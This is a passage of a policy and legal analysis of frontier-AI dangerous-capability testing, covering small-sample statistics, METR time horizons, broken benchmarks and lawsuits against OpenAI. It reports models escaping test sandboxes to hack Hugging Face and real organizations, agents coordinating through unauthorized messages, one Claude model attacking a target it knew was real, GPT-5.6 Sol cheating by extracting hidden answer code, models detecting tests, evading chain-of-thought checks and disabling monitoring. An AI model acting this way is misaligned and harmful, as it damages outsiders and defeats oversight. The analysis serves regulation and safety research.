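Other measures somewhat favored AI. In the group with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3 percent in the group without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better at 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the estimate ranged from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

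The chat logs help explain why the models were not more useful. The models gave participants clear instructions for cell culture, but often gave incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents for DNA assembly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

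This trial measured what novices got out of the models, which is the evidence needed for a law aimed at uplift for ordinary people. The network test measured the most that AISI could get out of a model, which is more relevant to a law aimed at the worst plausible attacker. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants received the equipment and materials, never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, and used models that are now more than a year old.

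### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a research non-profit, developed a measure that is less tied to one threat. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. Long horizons matter in several scenarios because a model that can work alone for a day can do more damage than one that fails after ten minutes.

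In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first worked out how long people take to complete 170 tasks. The tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and ranged from one second to 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For example, if two people took one hour and four hours, the task would count as two hours long. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

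Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks produced a score instead of a clear success or failure, so the researchers set a pass mark based on human performance. For seven machine learning research tasks, the pass mark was the average score people reached after about eight hours.

The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is σ(0), or one half. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures.

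OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. It succeeded at only about half of tasks that long, so it could not be relied on to complete them. Horizons for 80 percent success were four to six times shorter, or about 22 minutes for o3 if the factor was five. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so o3 should also succeed at about 20 percent of tasks five times as long as its horizon, or roughly nine hours. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but not for a company that wants dependable work.

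How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a set of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. A regulator that set a threshold in hours would have to specify which group's times to use.

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI later calculated from METR's data that the 80 percent horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI also applied the method to its own cyber tasks, but Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Researchers need failures to fit a curve that shows where success starts to fall, so when a model almost never fails, they can say that its horizon is long but can't measure it.

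### How far testing has come in each domain

Cyber testing is the most mature, partly because a simulated computer network runs the same software as a real one and many of the tasks have clear answers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's test on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Models can also be tested by scanning real software for new flaws. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in such scans.

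Models are becoming too capable for the existing tests to measure their progress. Once a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished both of AISI's simulated networks, neither network could show much about how far later models had advanced. AISI is building harder ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Researchers can also now use AI agents to produce test networks in bulk. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that combined single weaknesses into 1,148 networks, based on 287 distinct chains of attack, and checked that each attack could work. The agents tested on these networks did much better at the early break-ins than at keeping an attack going across several machines, a difference that a single score for "hacking" would hide.

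In biology, tests of knowledge are well developed but tests of real-world use are not. Models already outperform experts on some question sets, so another high score adds little information. The trial by Hong and colleagues was the first large test of whether models' knowledge helps novices in a laboratory, and it used models from mid-2025. Developers have since begun to test for other threats. Turner quotes OpenAI's descriptions of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra designs new methods for computational biology, and of a simulated laboratory where it plans changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms. These tests cover new discoveries and automated experiments, which could help an expert more than a novice. OpenAI calls some of the new tests exploratory, so a regulator could not yet set a pass mark for them.

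OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, thought the model probably wasn't Critical in biology but was not confident of that.

Chemistry seems to get much less attention than biology, even though companies usually group the two together. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and judging by their names, all are about biology. A legal standard that covered chemical weapons would have few established tests to refer to.

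Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes in ways that people can't easily stop. Testing for it is harder, because testers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or takes forbidden shortcuts when offered them. AISI and Apollo Research, an outside testing group, also contributed evaluations.

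Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain the model. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic acknowledged makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 could be behaving more safely in general, or only when it detects a test.

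OpenAI's models also show signs of recognizing tests. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading checks on its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Models' answers may also depend on who they think is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected if models can tell a test from real use.

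Events outside the planned tests can also change a developer's assessment. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to measure hacking ability.

Automated AI research is a concern because models that speed up their own development could produce new dangers faster than testers can find them. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for "AI Self-Improvement". The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections of tests for both the High and Critical levels in biology, but only for High in AI self-improvement.

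The available tasks resemble pieces of research work. METR's seven machine-learning tasks, for instance, each last eight hours and have automatic scoring. Real research often lacks such clear feedback, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although they were improving at a similar rate on both. The most important thing to measure is how much the model speeds up a company's research. To measure that, testers would need records of the company's own work, including failed projects, which no simulated environment can supply.

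## How much do the test results prove?

Most dangerous-capability tests rest on few attempts, because each one takes a lot of computing power or weeks of people's time. With so few attempts, the results are consistent with a wide range of capability levels. More attempts would narrow that range, but they wouldn't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, which can also happen.

### What ten attempts can show

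In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over the whole of AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimated success rate of 30 percent, but models with quite different true rates could easily have had the same result. The exact 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95 percent of the time, runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 series of ten attempts, and a model with a true rate of 65 percent would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely.

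A newer checkpoint succeeded 6 times in 10 the next month, which gives a range of about 26 to 88 percent. That range overlaps so much with the earlier version's that the scores alone can't show that the newer version was better. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the two versions' 20 attempts, one version would have led by three or more about 37 percent of the time. AISI had better evidence of progress from its industrial simulation, which only the newer checkpoint completed.

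A model that fails a task ten times in a row in testing could still have a true success rate of nearly 26 percent, by the usual standard of 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is p, the model fails all ten times with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. An attacker who made ten attempts with a model that had this success rate would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

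| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible (one-sided 95 percent bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |

Drug regulators have a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. If none of the n patients in a trial had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance favors this rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30, and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. For smaller samples, a regulator would need the full formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes also works at other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the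 true success rate could be as high as 37 percent even after ten failures in ten attempts.

A regulator could write this kind of limit into a standard, for example by requiring a success rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed, since 300 attempts could use 30 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

Many published error bars also make small tests look more precise than they are. The usual formula is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. If all ten attempts fail, r is zero and so is the margin of error, as if the testers were certain. In simulations with known true rates, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time with 100 data points.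 *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that a similar standard method was right only about 72 percent of the time with 15 yes-or-no results.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, because the exact method tends to give ranges wider than necessary. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is about 11 to 60 percent, which is narrower than the exact range but would hardly change a regulator's decision.

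All of these calculations assume that the attempts are independent samples of what the regulator wants to measure. But ten attempts on one simulated network measure how the model does on that network, and a hundred more would reveal little about how it does on others. A regulator who cares about companies in general needs tests on many different networks. Bowyer and colleagues found a related problem in tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. With little data, even the standard correction for grouping gave unreliable intervals.

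### Why the biology trial could not settle the question of uplift

The precision of a 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues depended mostly on how many people succeeded, and few did. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did 5 of the 76 without it, so the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95 percent interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, making no difference or more than doubling it.

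The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. On those assumptions, 75 people in each group would have given the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because far fewer people succeeded, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

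A trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting doubled odds, by the standard formula. That is more than five times the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, whose participants each worked in a laboratory for eight weeks. A developer that cited this trial as proof that its models give novices no uplift would be claiming far more than the researchers did.

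The results could also be used to argue the opposite. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of the 64 with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 of the 64 without it. A difference that large would be unlikely if AI had no effect, but this was one of many comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, to guard against choosing a convenient one later. They reduced the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the laboratory work was over, but before they knew who had been in which group. A developer that has already seen its results could choose a convenient pass mark, so a legal standard should make developers fix the measure and the pass mark before they run the test.

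### When the test measures something else

Even a very large trial would not have shown whether its tasks were a good stand-in for making a weapon. Test tasks can be easier or harder than real ones. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a well-guarded company, but it may be harder to attack than the worst-protected company a criminal could find among thousands. So a regulator can't correct for the lack of realism by discounting every score by a fixed amount.

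Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a regulator needs to check the developer's effort as well as the score. The quality of that effort matters as well as the amount. In the biology trial, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues suspect that participants needed more skill at prompting than they could learn in the four-hour course. A determined group could spend months acquiring that skill.

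Models can also outgrow a test, as they are outgrowing AISI's simulated networks. A regulator that had set its threshold at finishing one of those networks could not tell a model just above the threshold from one far above it.

### Faulty questions

A test can be at the right level and still mark answers wrongly. For more than a year, developers showed their models' progress with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. OpenAI had engineers check every problem before publishing the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. Some of the automatic checks rejected correct programs for lacking a detail that the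 problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16 percent, were faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored at most about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

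Another fault raised scores. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, which it must have seen during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the descriptions alone. Nobody could say whether this fault raised scores more than the other lowered them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later also audited that test and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only about 70 percent of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80 percent must have passed some of the broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and warned that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases.

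Mathematicians had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that experts wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 and removed 12.

Programming and mathematics are not dangerous capabilities in themselves, but these tests probably had more outside scrutiny than most tests about weapons. Developers have good reason to keep questions about weapons secret, but that means fewer people can notice mistakes. A law that had named SWE-bench Verified and set a pass mark would have needed a new test in February 2026, and the replacement OpenAI suggested would have failed as well. A regulator that names particular tests would need the staff to audit them first and the power to withdraw them quickly.

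### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the questions are sound, but the testers have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

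METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated what would happen if it discarded those attempts or counted them as successes:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

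Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. With the same answers, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's usual rule and far above it if cheating counted as success. If METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate would be above the threshold, but the interval around it would include values well below.

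There is a case for each rule. If the aim is to learn whether a model can do a week of programming, it makes sense to fail a model that found the answer instead of doing the work. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks might reasonably see the cheating as a warning, because a model that can exploit a flaw in the test software has some of the skill an attacker wants. A standard would have to specify which ability the test is meant to measure. It would also have to set the exact instructions given to the model, because METR believes their wording affects how often models cheat.

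METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgment may well have been sound, but a developer preparing to comply with a numerical threshold could not have predicted it from the test alone.

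METR's estimates were already uncertain for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier and less capable model. METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. A regulator with a threshold of a full working day could still have used that estimate, because the whole range fell below the threshold. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule affected the result more than sampling error did.

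If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, repeating the test would not correct for this, because the model could detect it every time. Even 300 clean runs would show only how the model behaves in tests.

### When a test harms outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities caused real damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models, during cybersecurity tests, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

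Many of the models were looking for ways to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed in unauthorized messages to one another. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the tasks might have no known solution. Tasks with no solution usually make a score less accurate, but here they also gave capable models a reason to keep trying increasingly risky methods.

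The messages also revealed a gap in elicitation. OpenAI had meant the models to work separately, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, which let them do far more than one model could alone. A test that scores each attempt separately would not measure that ability.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One of its teams noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand their significance. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had brought misbehavior to light. The monitoring did find some of it, but that was little use when the information did not reach the people who could stop the tests.

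METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated the incident. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events from 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and the models' further intrusion into OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, left the connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems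 as part of the exercise. One kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 70,000 clean runs to show that the rate was lower than that, so ordinary testing probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. The advice to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects also applies here, because the earliest incident dated from April and Anthropic found it only when it searched the transcripts in July.

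The incidents also suggest that at least some real companies are no better defended than AISI's simulated networks, which lacked active defenders. The Claude models got into real organizations with basic techniques, and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

A state that orders these tests is making companies run capable models with some of their protections removed, often with instructions to attack something, so it has to regulate the testing as well as the model. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection beforehand and watching the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. A regulator could require both precautions from developers and outside contractors.

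A reporting deadline does little good unless developers must also read their test records promptly. Under SB 1047, the 72-hour reporting period for Anthropic's incidents would have started only when the company learned of them in July, even though the first one happened in April.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a problem. A law that requires testing should allow a pause like that, but should not let the developer release the model untested in the meantime. If a regulator required complete isolation, tests would be safer but less realistic, because a sealed network is less like the systems that attackers face. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to balance realism against safety. A state that requires realistic tests will have to decide that balance itself, because those at risk include companies that never agreed to take part.

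### Acting before the evidence is clear

The best reply to all these doubts is that a regulator can justify a precaution without a precise measurement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, and it tightened its security without waiting to be certain. It later placed Astra at that level, so its concern was correct by the company's own standard.

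The biology safeguards that several companies added in 2025, on similar grounds, are harder to judge. Hong and colleagues' trial of models from the same period would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, so although its results might suggest that the companies were too cautious, nobody knows whether they were.

How likely a harm must be to justify action depends on the consequences of acting unnecessarily and of failing to act. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would completely prevent a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, the minimum in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. On cost alone, the safeguard is worth having if the chance of the attack is above 1 percent. If preventing the attack instead required a delay that cost the developer $250 million, the chance would have to be above 50 percent. If the attack could also kill many people, a much smaller chance would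 justify either measure.

This arithmetic supports light precautions on weak evidence, but burdensome ones only when the evidence is stronger. For example, limiting a model's most dangerous functions to approved users is less burdensome than keeping the whole model off the market. It also lets the developer correct a mistake by widening access as better evidence arrives.

False alarms can still do harm, because software companies use the same models to find and repair flaws in their products, and restricting a model's cyber abilities may leave some of those flaws open to attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed. Adding more tests will not resolve the dilemma. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging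 a harmless model, the chance that at least one will do so is 64 percent. A regulator that banned models after any single positive result would soon ban harmless ones, so it would do better to treat the first positive as a reason to investigate further.

In the cases these laws address, missing a danger would usually do more harm than a false alarm, which is a good argument for acting on a "cannot rule out" finding. But no finite number of clean runs can prove that a model's success rate is zero, so a developer could say that it cannot rule out a danger for almost any capable model. If a regulator restricted models on that finding without saying how much doubt is acceptable, the restriction might never end. The regulator would need to state in advance what evidence would lift it, such as 300 clean runs across a varied set of networks, with the elicitation effort and the scoring rule fixed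 before the first run.

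## Can a laboratory's own assessment be used in law?

Courts can use a laboratory's assessment of its own models, and are most likely to consider it when an opponent quotes it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and relied partly on the company's reports of its own tests. A developer has a harder time using its assessment to prove that a model was safe, because the judge will ask whether the methods were reliable and could exclude the evidence over small samples, faulty questions or disputed scoring rules.

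### Five legal uses

How rigorous an assessment must be depends on what someone wants to prove with it.

| Legal use | What the assessment has to show | How rigorous it has to be |
|---|---|---|
| A filing that shows compliance | The developer ran the required tests and reported them honestly | Complete and truthful, even if the tests are weak |
| Evidence about reasonable care | What the developer knew or could have found out, and what it did about it | It varies, because a careless test is itself evidence of carelessness |
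| Proof of a broken commitment or a misleading claim | What the developer promised and what it did | Accurate records, often with no measurement of capability |
| Grounds for a court order | Harm will probably continue or recur unless the developer changes its conduct | Up to date, and about the systems that the order would cover |
| Expert evidence at trial | What a model could do, or whether it caused a particular harm | Reliable enough to meet the court's rules on experts |

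Whether a court admits the assessment also depends on who offers it. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it says is true. But federal and California rules both let a party use its opponent's statements, generally even if they are opinions or guesses. A system card is therefore fairly easy to use as evidence against the company that published it. California is stricter about statements by employees, who must have had authority to speak for the company, so an engineer's private message is harder to use there than a system card.

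This helps plaintiffs most at the start of a case, when they have seen few internal documents. When the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026, he claimed personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and made every other allegation "upon information and belief". The ten counts include negligence, according to PPC Land (2026), and one allegation concerns how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports that the state alleges OpenAI replaced months of testing with a one-week evaluation, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If Florida proves this, the shortness of the assessment will count against OpenAI whatever the results were.

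A developer that offers its own assessment in its defense gets no such help. It can try the hearsay exception for routine business records, but judges distrust records that a company made with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court excluded a train engineer's statement that a railroad had taken after a crossing accident, because the railroad's business was running trains, not litigation. A capability test run before release is more routine than that statement, but the developer would probably still need a witness to explain the results, and that witness would have to satisfy the rules on experts.

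### Breaking a published framework

An outsider can sometimes compare a developer's safety framework with its conduct without running any test. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried this in February 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the framework's High threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against misaligned behavior such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, the company might have violated SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

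OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the company that drafted it. A safety framework is not an ordinary contract, however, and a judge may hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear promise. But if ambiguity works as a defense, developers have a reason to write vaguely.

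The dispute was about what the framework required, so a better test of GPT-5.3-Codex would not have settled it. A regulator could prevent many such disputes by requiring developers to write each commitment as an if-then statement, such as "if we rate a model High for cybersecurity, we will have these four safeguards working before release". It could also require them to publish any change of interpretation before they rely on it.

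A company can also make binding promises to the state. OpenAI signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes POLITICO's reporting, the agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. Minutes of that committee's meetings could be better evidence than benchmark scores, because they would show what the company's reviewers knew and when.

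### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta filed his suit over the July attack on Hugging Face in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He had opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

Bonta brought two claims against OpenAI, neither under a law written for AI (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is for public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number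 of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI:

- The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.
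- In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, as Bonta points out in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

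These statements suggest that OpenAI knew about the danger, which supports Bonta's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). They also contradict the assurances of strict controls and constant oversight that he says OpenAI gave the public. He can make both arguments without a precise estimate of any model's abilities.

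Bonta referred to "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached a forbidden website and one that stole data might both count as a loss of control. Before drawing conclusions from the total, a judge would want to know how OpenAI defined "loss of control" and how thoroughly it searched. A company that searches harder will find more incidents and look worse than one that barely searches.

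OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He also said the company had published technical and independent reports, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told journalists it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times. But in a passage of its complaint quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

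Bonta wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far higher if the judge counted each person misled as a separate violation. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might lead to an order to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and to a fuller account of what happened, through the documents OpenAI would have to hand over. A settlement could prevent that fuller account from emerging.

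As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim. If the case goes to trial, a judge will probably decide it without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that parties have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Jury instructions like those the Division was to draft would not have helped in such a case, but its technical guidance might have.

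Other plaintiffs are using developers' words in similar ways. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a state law against computer hacking, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI called it "completely without merit". The group doesn't claim to be a victim of the attack, which is a weakness because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not the Attorney General, to have lost money or property.

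On 12 November, several nonprofits sued five developers to stop them from developing more advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2025 that AI development had a 25 percent chance of leading to disastrous outcomes. Such a statement may help prove that Anthropic knew of a risk, but it would be poor evidence of the risk's size because it is one man's judgment and not based on measurement.

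### Following the rest of the industry

Pusateri's point about "every major AI lab" has some factual support, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems broke into places they should not have. But if OpenAI used that point to argue in court that its testing was reasonable, the argument would conflict with The T.J. Hooper, a tugboat case which held that a common industry practice can still be negligent.

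In March 1928, two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Only one tug company routinely equipped its boats with radios, so the owner could say it had followed the industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. Receivers were cheap and reliable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry may lag in adopting such devices and that "courts must in the end say what is required."

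Industry custom still matters as evidence. A developer that skips a precaution all its competitors take will have trouble explaining why, while following custom helps a developer's case but doesn't decide it. California's standard jury instruction on custom is much the same, and SB 1047's final text would have treated comparisons with other developers' protocols similarly.

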